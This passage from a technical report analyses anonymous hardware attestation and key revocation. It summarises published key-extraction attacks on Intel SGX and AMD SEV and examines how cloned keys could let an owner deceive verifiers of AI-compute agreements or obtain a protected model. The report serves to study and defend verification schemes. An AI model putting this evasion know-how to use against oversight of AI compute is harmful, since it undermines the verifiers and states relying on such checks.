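| 30% | 83% | 2.3 years | 1.0 million |
| 50% | 97% | 1.4 years | 0.6 million |

Even if the authority had a 50% chance of finding the key each year, verifiers would accept about 600,000 signatures on average before the authority found it. Verifiers that had kept the signatures could test them afterwards, but they would already have acted on them.

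Sending out the list faster would help much less than finding the key sooner. A verifier that downloads the list once a month accepts at most about 36,000 more signatures after the authority lists the key. That is about 2% of the 1.7 million it accepts on average when the chance of recovering the key is 10%.

In a model of AACS, Princeton CITP similarly assumed that the attacker was equally likely to break a new player on any day. But in that model, the authority could ban a player once the attacker had used it to release films or their keys, so the attacker had to choose between using a player and keeping it safe from a ban. Someone with a cloned member key faces less of a trade-off, because using the key doesn't give the authority a copy of it.

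The number of clones has no direct effect on the chance of recovery. If the same five employees ran 500 clones instead of fifty, they would produce 4.8 million signatures in 400 days, but their chance of losing the key would still be 10% per year.

### Few thefts, many clones

Brickell and Li expected revocation to be rare because attacks on hardware "are not scalable". An attack that takes weeks in a laboratory must be repeated for each chip. They used this argument to defend their scheme, which is efficient only if the revocation lists are short. The argument is reasonable for that purpose, as long as extraction requires a physical attack on each chip.

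Even if thieves have few keys, they can do a lot of harm, because one key can serve any number of clones. If extracting a key costs $100,000, for example, that adds $2,000 to the cost of each of 50 clones, but only $20 to the cost of each of 5,000. Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2019) make the same point about Intel's SGX in *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow*. Until Intel revokes a leaked attestation key, that one key can serve every fake SGX machine, and remote parties can't tell these machines from real ones.

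A physical attacker can also choose the most convenient chip. *One Glitch to Rule Them All (2021)* describes an attack on AMD's SEV, a processor feature that protects a cloud customer's virtual machine from the server's operator. The attack uses fault injection, which disturbs a running chip to make it malfunction. Keys extracted from any one SEV-capable processor are enough to forge attestations, so the attacker can buy a processor instead of getting access to the customer's server in a guarded data centre. AMD had no mechanism to limit how long these keys remained valid. Its newer keys change with the firmware version, but they all derive from one secret in the chip, so an attacker who extracts that secret can calculate the keys for every version.

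Van Bulck and colleagues extracted SGX attestation keys with software alone, which also undermined the assumption that extraction takes a physical attack. They exploited a flaw in how Intel processors save time by starting on instructions before they finish checking whether the program may read the data involved. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory.

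In the Foreshadow attack, the discarded instructions use one secret byte to choose which of 256 memory slots to load into the cache. The attacker then times a read from each slot, and the fastest one reveals the byte. By repeating this, Van Bulck and colleagues obtained the sealing key that Intel's quoting enclave, the protected program that signs attestations, uses to encrypt its stored data. They could then decrypt the attestation key.

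Other researchers found different ways to reach the same stored key. *SgxPectre Attacks (2018)* notes that the operating system has to pass the encrypted key file to the quoting enclave, so an attacker who controls the operating system already has the file. The attacker can pause the enclave while it decrypts the file and read the sealing key from the enclave's memory. *CacheOut (2020)* reports recovering a sealing key on a laptop, with a final search that took five seconds. The laptop's key file contained only test keys, but the same team later extracted production EPID keys from a desktop computer.

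Brickell and Li expected only physical attacks to work if hardware provided both secure storage for the key and a protected environment for using it. SGX arguably didn't meet this condition, because it kept the encrypted key in ordinary storage and decrypted it on a processor that also ran the attacker's software. Still, the assumption that only physical attacks would work failed for SGX, which became a major use of EPID.

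The same software attack may work on every machine with the flaw, so a thief could collect a reserve of keys and switch to a new one whenever the authority added the current one to the revocation list. Fixing the flaw protects keys that haven't been taken yet, but doesn't by itself disable the stolen ones.

A short revocation list can't show whether thefts are as rare as Brickell and Li expected. A list of three keys could mean that thieves extracted only three and the authority found them all, or that thieves extracted 300 and kept 297 secret.

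## Can a cloned key be noticed or shut out without being recovered?

A verifier can sometimes notice a cloned key by counting signatures. This works only under a named base, where a chip's pseudonym recurs, because random bases hide how heavily a key is used.

### Counting under a named base

Ge and Tate suggest combining the server's name with the date to make a base that lasts one day. Suppose each chip attests to a server once an hour, and the server allows 30 signatures a day under one pseudonym. An honest chip needs 24, which leaves six for restarts and retries.

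| Who is signing | Signatures per pseudonym per day | Result with a limit of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The original chip | 24 | Passes |
| The original and one clone | 48 | Caught |
| 100 clones, with the original switched off | 2,400 | Caught |
| One clone, with the original switched off | 24 | Passes |
| 100 clones sharing 80 stolen keys | 30 | Passes |
| 100 clones of one key, spread over 80 servers | 30 at each server | Passes |

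With one clone running beside the original, the server receives the 31st signature in the sixteenth hour. It can then detect that something is wrong with the key, but it cannot identify which signatures came from the clone. Refusing the pseudonym also shuts out the owner, and it works only until midnight, when the base changes and the same key produces a new pseudonym.

A single clone that replaces the original signs as often as the original did, so counting signatures can't reveal it. A thief who owns the chip can easily arrange this. A thief who can't switch the chip off could still use the six spare signatures each day.

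Counting signatures still greatly limits how much a hidden key can be used. The fifty clones in the earlier example made 1,200 signatures a day, and a limit of 30 a day would cut this by a factor of 40. If the authority has a 10% chance of recovering the key each year, the limit reduces the average number of accepted signatures over the hardware's life from 1.7 million to about 43,000.

To keep 100 clones running against one server, the thief would need 80 keys. At the earlier illustrative price of $100,000 per extraction, those keys would cost $8 million, compared with $100,000 for the one key needed without the limit. The limit therefore helps if each extraction takes weeks in a laboratory, but it helps much less against a software attack that works on every machine with the same flaw.

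Spreading the signatures over several servers is easier for the thief, because it takes only one key. Each server has its own base, so the servers can't link the chip's pseudonyms to add up their counts. A common base would let them do so, but it would also let them track honest chips from one server to another.

The limit of 30 works well here because the chips attest on a schedule. If they instead attested at random times, averaging 24 signatures a day, nearly one honest chip in ten would exceed 30 on any given day. Raising the limit to 50 would reduce false alarms to about one per million chips per day, but the server would catch an original and one clone on only about one day in three. It would still have about a 95% chance of catching them at least once in a week.

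*REM*, a 2017 design for blockchain mining on Intel's SGX processors, uses statistics in a similar way. A compromised processor can forge reports of its work, so the system rejects a block from a miner who has been implausibly lucky. Here too, a stricter test catches more cheats but also rejects more blocks from honest miners.

### One registration per key

Counting is simplest when a chip needs to attest only once. Brickell and Li's slide presentation *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)* recommends a named base for opening accounts because, with random bases, one extracted key could open many accounts at the same institution. It suggests a bank could keep its base permanently, while a streaming service such as Netflix could change it daily. Two devices then couldn't use the same extracted key at the streaming service on the same day.

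The film ripper described earlier relies on content keys that a thief obtains with a stolen member key, and the choice of base determines how many the thief can get. If the server gives each pseudonym one content key, the thief gets at most one with a permanent base but can get 365 a year with a base that changes daily. With a permanent base, only one of the owner and the thief can register. If the owner has already registered, the stolen key is useless at that server. If the thief registers first, the server turns the owner away, and the owner's complaint may be the first sign of the theft.

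### The cost to honest owners

A named base makes an honest chip's signatures linkable for as long as the base is in use. If a customer gives a name in one transaction, the server can attach that name to everything else the chip signs under the same base. Brickell and Li reported in 2007 that privacy advocates were "not fond of" this option.

A short-lived base reduces the harm but also limits what the verifier can learn from a chip's behaviour. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, a US National Security Agency presentation, Benoy (2011) points out that unlinkable signatures make it hard to apply a rule such as "three strikes and you're out", because the verifier can't tell whether three offences came from one chip.

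Chips lose less privacy if the verifier links only a one-time step. A server that hands out one content key per chip needs to recognise a chip only when it asks for a key, and Brickell and Li note that nobody can link this request to the chip's dealings with other verifiers. Hourly attestation is harder to protect this way because the server has to count each chip's transactions.

### Counting first, attesting later

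In 2004, Camenisch proposed getting around this by counting in a separate step. The chip first attests under a long-term named base to a counting service, which Camenisch calls a Privacy CA, though the verifier can run it itself. The service checks the pseudonym against the list of extracted keys and counts how often it has appeared recently. If the count is within the limit, the service issues a single-use anonymous credential called a frequency certificate. Later, the chip attests to the verifier under a random base and proves that it has a certificate.

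The certificate must be impossible to trace, reuse or pass on. To prepare one, the host computer picks a random string and hashes it with the verifier's name. The counting service signs the hash without seeing it, much as an issuer signs a member key. When the host uses the certificate, it reveals the string, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that the string is new. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the service signed this hash, without revealing the signature.

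The counting service never received the string, so it can't match the certificate to the request even if it pools its records with the verifier. The verifier's record of used strings prevents a second use of the certificate, and the name in the hash prevents its use at another verifier.

If owners could pass certificates on, a thief who had used up the day's allowance could buy spare ones from the owners of idle chips. To prevent this, the issuer puts a number unique to each TPM into that TPM's attestation credential. The frequency certificate contains the same number, and the host proves that the two match without revealing it. Clones of one chip share its number and can exchange certificates, but they also share its pseudonym, so together they get only 30 certificates a day.

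This arrangement also solves two problems with daily bases. The counting service learns when a chip asks for certificates but not what it does with them, so it can keep the same base for years, and a ban on a pseudonym doesn't expire at the end of the day. Several verifiers could also require certificates from the same service, which would count a key's use across all of them. The verifiers would have to trust the service to count honestly, but owners wouldn't have to trust it with their privacy. A single clone would still pass if the original chip had been silenced.

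The protection can fail if a chip uses a certificate soon after requesting it. If the records show a request at 10:02 and a use at 10:03, that may be enough to link the two, so the host should collect certificates in advance. An expiry date can also link them if it is too precise, so Camenisch suggests specifying only the day. He sees no strong reason to have an expiry date at all, because each certificate works only once.

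The risk of key theft is a reason to give certificates an expiry date. In Camenisch's protocol, only the counting service tests the pseudonym against the list of extracted keys, so listing a key blocks new certificates but not those the thief already has. A thief who saved 30 certificates a day for 100 days could use all 3,000 after the key was listed. If certificates expired at the end of each day, the thief would have at most 30 left.

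Camenisch designed the scheme to work with existing, unmodified TPMs. The host does the extra work, and only the issuer's joining procedure and the software around the chip need to change.

### Credentials that expose their own copies

Other schemes make overuse visible without a named base. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) discusses an earlier design by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen that allows one anonymous use per time period. In Schnorr's proof, two answers prepared with the same throwaway number reveal the secret. The design makes this number depend on the secret and the current period, and the signer must prove that it used the right number. If the original and a clone both sign in the same period, their answers therefore reveal the secret.

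With the small numbers used earlier, suppose the key f is 7 and the throwaway number for this hour is 4. The original receives challenge 5 and answers 4 + 5·7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11. The clone receives challenge 2 and answers 4 + 2·7 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Subtracting the answers gives −1, or 10 modulo 11, and subtracting the challenges gives 3. A verifier that sees both answers can therefore solve 3·f = 10 modulo 11 and recover the key, f = 7, without finding the thief.

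The design would take a lot of computation, about 1,400 exponentiations per use to limit a cheat's chance of success to one in a million. Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues replaced it with a scheme based on electronic cash, in which each member has n tokens that renew every period. Showing a token takes 35 multi-base exponentiations (each combining several powers in one calculation), or 13 if the limit is one token per period. An EPID signature takes four, according to Brickell and Li's slides, although the underlying groups differ.

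Each token has a serial number that looks random, and a clone has the same tokens as the original. If n is 30 and the two devices sign a total of 48 times in a day, at least 18 of the signatures must repeat a serial number. Verifiers that share their records can detect the repeats even if the thief uses a different verifier each time. Using a token twice also identifies the member, and an extension can trace all the member's past and future tokens. The victim of a theft would so lose their anonymity along with the thief. Another extension tolerates a fixed number of repeats, such as those from a sensor that restarts and loses its record of having already reported.

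*Lattice-Based Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication with Attribute-Based Credentials* (2025) describes a scheme that makes a user's identity public if, and only if, the user authenticates more than k times. Its security relies on lattice problems, which should be hard even for quantum computers. The scheme guarantees that nobody can falsely accuse an honest user of exceeding the limit, but this wouldn't help a user whose key has been cloned, because the clone's uses count as that user's.

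*VeilFL* (2026) applies the idea to federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model by submitting updates. Each anonymous submission includes a tag, made by raising a base to the participant's secret, as in DAA. If submissions in the same context have the same tag, the system excludes all of them before combining the updates. Participants can't get a new tag by renewing a credential, because the issuer requires the renewed credential to contain the same secret. Excluding duplicates stops a clone from submitting twice, but it also lets a thief cancel the owner's contribution by making a second submission with the stolen secret.

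### Credentials that change after each use

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a credential that holds a number of credits and becomes invalid when the client spends from it. The server then returns what the client needs to build a new credential with the remaining credits. If someone copies the credential, the server accepts the first copy it receives and rejects the other as already spent.

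For example, suppose a thief copies a credential with 100 credits and spends one. The thief gets a new credential with 99 credits, and the owner's copy stops working. The owner's next request fails, which is evidence of copying. If the owner spends first, the thief's copy stops working instead. Either way, the two devices can't keep spending independently, even if their combined use would stay below a daily limit.

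A thief could still pass the current credential from one clone to the next. At 2,400 requests a day, each clone would have 36 seconds to finish before the next one needed it, so the number of credits might be the real limit. The server can also end the chain at any time, without identifying the client, by refusing to return a new credential.

Copying the credential is different from stealing the attestation key that a chip might use to obtain it. A thief with the attestation key could request a new credential whenever the old one ran out, unless the issuer limited how many each chip could have. The draft specifies how the issuer creates a credential but leaves the details of attestation out of scope, so the issuer would have to set that limit itself, for example with a count under a named base. The organisation that issues the credentials must also be the one that accepts them, and it must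 store the record of spent credentials reliably, because old copies may work again if the record is lost.

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, by Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, specifies a related credential that a client can show a fixed number of times without the server being able to link the showings. The working group stopped work on the design in July 2026, according to the record for *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). It hadn't found an attractive version whose showings would stay unlinkable against a quantum computer.

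### Banning a pseudonym or a signature

Noticing a clone is useful only if the verifier can then exclude it. EPID's verifier blacklist lets a verifier ban a pseudonym without knowing the key. Intel intends it for cases where a verifier no longer trusts a signer but lacks the evidence to ask the issuer for a wider ban, for example after a complaint about a customer. The chip does no extra work, because the verifier only compares pseudonyms.

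An entry works only while the chip and the verifier use the same named base as when the verifier added it. In the small group modulo 23, a verifier with base 3 could ban key 7 by listing its pseudonym, 2. That entry doesn't work for a verifier with base 4, where the same key's pseudonym is 8, and it stops working for the first verifier if that verifier changes its base. A verifier that wants lasting bans must therefore keep the same base, which makes honest chips linkable for as long as the bans last.

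Signature-based revocation works at every verifier and with any base, because a clone of the compromised key can't prove that it didn't make the listed signature. The issuer doesn't need the key to revoke it, but somebody must first show that a particular signature is bad.

Brickell and Li's slides give an example of such evidence. A customer's device creates a login key for a bank and signs a statement that the private half will stay inside the device. If the private half later turns up in malware, the statement was false, and the signed statement goes on the list. A high count is weaker evidence because it may have an innocent cause, such as a faulty program that keeps retrying.

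Weak standards of evidence would also put privacy at risk. Benoy warns that someone who can influence the signature-based list may be able to link honest chips to their signatures. A verifier could get a customer's old signature listed, then watch for a chip that can't prove it didn't produce that signature. The verifier can also disguise the pseudonym before submitting it, so the entry may not reveal its source. EPID chips check that the revocation authority has signed the list, which stops verifiers from inventing their own lists, but chips still depend on the authority to reject bad requests.

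### Revoking the whole group

If nobody can isolate the stolen key, the issuer can still revoke the whole group. If one chip is compromised, this stops its clones but also bans 999 honest chips in a group of 1,000 and 999,999 in a group of 1,000,000. If 2% of the honest devices never joined a replacement group, perhaps because they are rarely online, about 20 devices would stay banned in the small group and 20,000 in the large one.

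Small groups also make cloning easier to notice when signatures use random bases, because a signature shows which group the signer belongs to. If 1,000 chips each attest hourly to the same verifier, the group normally produces 24,000 signatures a day. A hundred clones attesting at the same rate add 2,400, an increase of 10%. In a group of a million chips, they add only 0.01%, which normal variation would probably hide. But a signature from a small group also reveals more about the signer.

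The issuer must also keep the thief out of the replacement group. In their slides, Brickell and Li propose that a chip prove to the issuer that it isn't on either revocation list, and suggest that it should probably also show its pseudonym under the issuer's own named base. The issuer can then limit each old key to one new membership, even without knowing that the key was stolen.

If the owner rejoins first, the thief is shut out. If the thief rejoins first, the issuer rejects the owner, who then has reason to complain, but the thief can clone the new key in the meantime. Requiring the endorsement key as well would stop a thief who has only the member key. Expiring credentials would force every chip through the same check regularly, even without an emergency.

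### Authorities that can open signatures

An authority able to open signatures could identify the chip that made a suspicious signature and ban that chip at every verifier, without having its member key. The authority could also count a chip's signatures across verifiers that use random bases, if those verifiers sent it the signatures they received. EPID's designers rejected an opening authority on privacy grounds.

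Some newer designs include such an authority. Correia, Santos and Rodrigues (2025), in *LARA*, describe an anonymous authentication system for settings such as vehicle networks, where a trusted authority already issues pseudonyms. The authority knows each client's identity and all its pseudonyms, so it can revoke a client as soon as an administrator orders it, without an extracted key.

*LARA*'s revocation lists also don't let verifiers link a revoked client's past activity, as a published member key would. Each list comes with a new random seed, and a client authenticates by signing that seed with the key for one of its pseudonyms. The list contains the encoded signatures that revoked clients would produce for the same seed, and these don't match the signatures they made for earlier lists. Clients can check the list before they reveal a pseudonym, so the authority can't ban them secretly.

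The authority can still trace them secretly. Correia and colleagues assume that it doesn't collude with verifiers, and suggest splitting its role between separate organisations where collusion is a concern. Even with this power, the authority can't tell from a signature whether the original chip or a clone made it. If a single clone has replaced the original, the authority can identify the chip the key came from, but it needs some other reason to suspect that chip.

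## Would private-key revocation work for AI accelerators?

AI accelerators are the chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that companies use to train and run AI models. Most in use are NVIDIA designs, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). NVIDIA's chips attest with certificates that identify them, so NVIDIA can ban a compromised chip without having its private key. A private-key revocation list would matter only if a future scheme for overseeing AI required accelerators to attest anonymously.

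### How NVIDIA's accelerators attest

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, used NVIDIA's patents and presentations, along with experiments on its open-source driver, to work out how the H100, a data-centre GPU, attests. The H100 supports confidential computing, a set of hardware features meant to protect a customer's code and data even from whoever operates the machine. Each GPU has its own identity key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture, and a certificate for that key. The GPU signs reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at startup and certifies with the identity key.

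To check a GPU, a verifier goes through these steps:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key's certificate up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one.
2. It asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
3. It requests a signed report containing 64 measurements, which include hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings, and checks the signature.
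4. It compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver.

The second step uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the server gives the status of device identity certificates in real time, and each request names a certificate. NVIDIA can therefore ban one GPU by changing its certificate's status. A verifier that queries the server for every attestation detects the ban immediately, whereas one that uses a private-key revocation list must first download the new version.

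The certificate identifies the GPU in every attestation, which is what EPID's designers wanted to avoid. The status requests also let NVIDIA see which GPU someone is checking and when. This probably matters less for a rented GPU than for a laptop, because one GPU may serve many customers and identifying it reveals little about any of them.

Changing a chip's key isn't enough to ban a clone. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, describes devices whose identity key depends on their firmware. If the firmware changes, the device can't use its old certificate unless the old firmware is restored. The group calls this deactivation, and says that permanent revocation needs a separate mechanism, such as a revocation list. A thief who had copied the old key would still have it after the update, along with its unrevoked certificate.

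NVIDIA's accelerators, then, don't use anonymous attestation. AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei also design accelerators, and NVIDIA's practice doesn't settle how theirs attest.

### Hiding the work or hiding the chip

Several groups have proposed using attestation to check whether AI developers follow rules, including rules agreed between rival states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) explains that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that others are doing the same, but they won't accept checks that expose valuable models, algorithms or user data.

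*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor the accelerator's work and sign claims about it. If three accelerators did 2, 3 and 4 units of computation on a model, their guarantee processors could combine signed receipts and certify only that the total was below 10. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also proposes privacy-preserving measurements, such as measurements of a workload's size or hours of operation.

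These proposals hide what a chip has been doing, and they can do that without hiding which chip signed. Some oversight mechanisms depend on knowing which chip it is. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes giving every chip a unique identity, secured by a private key or by a physical unclonable function, which derives a secret from tiny differences between manufactured parts. A plain serial number wouldn't be enough because an adversary could fake it.

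David Dalrymple's original idea for these devices came closest to anonymity. The chips would enforce agreed rules by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned each one or where it was. This was meant to protect people from invasions of privacy and abuses of power.

Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions couldn't work this way. Nobody could justify fully trusting the tamper protection until the devices had been widely used, so inspectors would have to examine some of them, which would require a register of owners and locations. Aarne and Petrie (2025) add in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a register would also help to show who was responsible for a violation and to find stockpiles of chips without the protection.

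A state might still want its chips to be anonymous. Even if what the chips computed stayed secret, a rival that could recognise each chip might learn which chips work together, when a site expands and how often the hardware fails. Anonymous signatures would hide much of this, but so would combined receipts for a whole data centre.

An intermediary could hide it too. Intel's attestation service already forwards evidence from up to eight GPUs at a time to NVIDIA's service for checking. A service like this could tell the other party only that the chips had passed, much as a Privacy CA does. But rival states would have to agree on who ran the service, and a Chinese developer might not accept an American company.

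### When the owner is the adversary

In the consumer cases, the chip's owner was often the victim of the theft. But under an agreement on AI, the owner may be the party trying to deceive the verifier, and it keeps the chip in its own building for years.

The threat model for NVIDIA's attestation includes a malicious cloud administrator with access to the server, but Gu and colleagues report that it excludes advanced physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package, as highly impractical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a state with physical access. For Intel's SGX, *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) considers it reasonable to assume that such an attacker could extract the signing key and forge attestations.

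Cost would not deter a state, because extracting one key at the earlier illustrative price of $100,000 would cost a ten-thousandth as much as a billion-dollar data centre. The need for secrecy limits a company more than a state. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone involved might become a whistleblower, while a state could assign hundreds of specialists. They also cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests.

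An owner secretly breaking an agreement gains nothing from sharing its key, and a leak could expose the violation, so it has reason to keep the key private. As described earlier, the authority is least likely to recover a key that is used privately.

A consumer device may attest to thousands of unrelated services, but an accelerator covered by an agreement might attest to only one inspectorate or a handful of them. This helps the verifier, because the inspectorates could all use the same named base and add up their counts.

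### What makers and proposals do about extraction

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors. Makers can respond with new firmware and new keys, although AMD's new keys still derive from one secret in the chip. Baker and colleagues point out that makers can fix some flaws in firmware but usually can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture. A serious flaw in an accelerator could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

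Baker and colleagues also doubt that makers look hard enough for such flaws. Intel reported that its own staff had found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024, and NVIDIA said it had no programme to pay outsiders for finding them. Some products have improved, however. In the early 2010s, people commonly bypassed the iPhone's secure start-up, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years.

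The oversight proposals focus on preventing key extraction or making it leave evidence. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the enclosure would detect tampering and erase the signing key, and could also permanently disable the accelerator. Another option is to derive the key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's wall, so breaking the wall destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne caution that reading the mesh might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors.

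Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, because perfect tamper-proofing is unrealistic. Tamper evidence is more achievable, but a private-key revocation list needs the key itself, and an inspector may learn that somebody has opened a chip without learning the key.

Baker and colleagues write that cryptographic systems commonly include revocation, which keeps stolen keys from becoming "permanent vulnerabilities". They are discussing a chip designer's power to sign firmware. A verifier can reject a firmware-signing key by its public half, just as it can reject a GPU's identity key by its certificate. An anonymous member key has no public half to reject, so a stolen one could remain a vulnerability for as long as verifiers accept the group, unless someone recovers the key or adds a signature made with it to a revocation list.

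### What a clone would make a verifier believe

A cloned key could lead a verifier to accept undeclared hardware as a declared chip. Suppose a developer allows its model to run only on approved accelerators, which receive it in encrypted form. A machine with a cloned key might pass as one of them and obtain the model. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker may need to compromise only one device to take a powerful model out of a protected system.

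The verifier could also believe that a chip is configured as promised when it isn't. Whoever has the key can sign any measurements, so a false report could describe approved firmware or a permitted workload. This would undermine compute accounting, in which a developer shows that its reported work adds up to the full capacity of its declared chips. The owner could run other work on a declared chip while a clone used the chip's key to report permitted work.

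A private-key revocation list doesn't help against a hidden data centre that never attests, because such a data centre doesn't need a cloned key. It also doesn't help against a chip smuggled abroad with its key intact, because that chip isn't a clone.

### One stolen key among 100,000 chips

Suppose an owner has declared 100,000 accelerators, each of which attests to one verifier every hour. The owner extracts the key from one of them. The owner then stops 1,000 of the others from attesting, uses them for undeclared work, and signs in their place with 1,000 copies of the extracted key. The chip the key came from continues to attest as usual.

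The verifier still receives 100,000 valid signatures an hour. Whether it notices anything depends on what the signatures reveal.

| Type of attestation | What the verifier sees each hour | What it can do without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying certificates | 99,000 certificates, one of them used 1,001 times | Revoke that certificate and ask about the 1,000 missing chips |
| Anonymous, with a named base that changes hourly | 99,000 pseudonyms, one of them used 1,001 times | Refuse that pseudonym and demand an inspection |
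| Anonymous, with random bases | 100,000 unrelated signatures | Nothing, because nothing looks wrong |

With certificates, the verifier knows which key the owner has cloned and which chips have stopped attesting. With the named base, it can detect the cloning but can't tell which chips are involved. The owner would still have considerable privacy, because the verifier couldn't follow a chip from one hour to the next. If the clones kept attesting in the next hour, their new pseudonym would again appear 1,001 times, so the verifier could keep refusing them without a lasting ban.

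With random bases, the verifier can only count the total number of signatures. The count would catch an owner who added 1,000 clones while all 100,000 declared chips were still attesting, because 100,000 chips can't produce 101,000 signatures in one hour. But some chips are usually out of service. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. If 2% of the declared chips were offline, 2,000 clones could attest without pushing the total above 100,000.

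To avoid repeated certificates or pseudonyms, the owner would have to extract a separate key from each chip it wanted to use secretly. Extracting 1,000 keys at $100,000 each would cost $100 million, which a state could still afford. The risk that inspectors would find the tampering is a larger problem for the owner than the cost.

The table below assumes that inspectors examine a random 1,000 of the 100,000 chips each year and recognise tampering whenever they see it. The chance of finding at least one of n tampered chips is then about 1 − 0.99^n.

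| Chips used secretly | Chance of discovery per year, random bases (one tampered chip) | Chance of discovery per year, certificates or a shared named base (one tampered chip for each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% |

Aarne and Petrie apply the same reasoning to checks on newly made devices. Random inspection works well against large-scale tampering, and counting forces anyone cheating on a large scale to tamper with many devices. Anonymous attestation with random bases removes this advantage, because a single tampered chip can supply keys for any number of clones.

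These figures are optimistic for the verifier, because a software attack might leave no physical marks, and a state might be able to repair an enclosure well enough to fool an inspector. All three types of attestation also fail against an owner who replaces one chip with one clone. This matters little for a limit on total computation, since one chip is 0.001% of the declared capacity, but one swapped chip could be enough to steal a model.

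### What the list could still do

If the verifier did obtain the stolen key, a private-key list would work as well as it does for consumer chips. Testing 2.4 million signatures a day against one key would take only about a minute and a half on one processor core at the Curve25519 speed given earlier, or somewhat longer on a curve that supports pairings.

The verifier could also test old signatures. Storing the base and pseudonym from every signature would take about 154 megabytes a day, or 56 gigabytes a year. If the key surfaced after 400 days of cloning, the verifier would find about 9.6 million matches, compared with 9,600 from one honest chip. The first hour with more than one match would show when the clones started signing alongside the original.

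This record could be more useful than the ban. A film company that learns of a theft after 400 days has already lost its films, but states that discover a violation late can still respond. Owners would also know that one leak could expose the whole history of their cloning, which might deter some from starting.

An insider is the most plausible source of such a leak. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively easy to set up, although the success of these programmes depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. An insider who copied the key would provide unusually strong evidence, since the verifier could test the key against saved signatures without trusting the insider. The owner could make this harder by storing the extracted key in a security module that doesn't let employees copy it. An insider could still report particular signatures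 as false, and the authority could put one of them on a signature-based revocation list.

Intelligence agencies, which Aarne and Petrie expect to search for violations, might also obtain a key. But an agency might hesitate to hand the key over for listing, because the owner would then learn that someone had broken into its systems, and the agency might prefer to keep watching.

Inspectors are more likely to find a tampered chip than a copy of its key. If the chip uses an identifying certificate, finding it is enough to ban it. With anonymous attestation, inspectors could have the chip sign a message and add the signature to a signature-based revocation list, which would block every clone. This requires that the chip still works and signs with its original key.

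Tamper protection could interfere with revocation. If the enclosure erased the key after the owner had copied it, the chip could no longer sign anything for the inspectors, but its clones could keep signing. The issuer-recommended revocation in Brickell and Li's 2007 scheme would work better in this case because it doesn't need the key. Data-centre hardware could easily compute the extra proofs for a short revocation list.

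Any form of revocation also depends on the owner still wanting to pass the checks. A state that openly abandoned the agreement wouldn't care whether the verifier accepted its signatures.

### Who would issue the credentials?

Anonymous attestation also requires rival states to trust the issuer. In the 100,000-chip case, an issuer under the owner's control could create and certify 1,000 new member keys. The owner would not need to extract any keys, so inspectors would have no tampered chip to find. Even with a shared named base, the verifier would see 100,000 different pseudonyms every hour, which is the expected number.

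With identifying certificates, the states could agree in advance on a register of 100,000 chips, and the verifier would notice any certificate that wasn't on it. Inspectors could also ask to see the chip behind any entry. The verifier can't check an anonymous credential against a register this way, because it can't tell which chip the credential belongs to.

The states themselves would therefore have to supervise how chips join the group. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of the main blocs watch the production of guarantee processors, and the same people could check that the issuer gave out only one credential for each chip they had inspected. They would have to do this from the start, because nobody could later identify extra members by their signatures.
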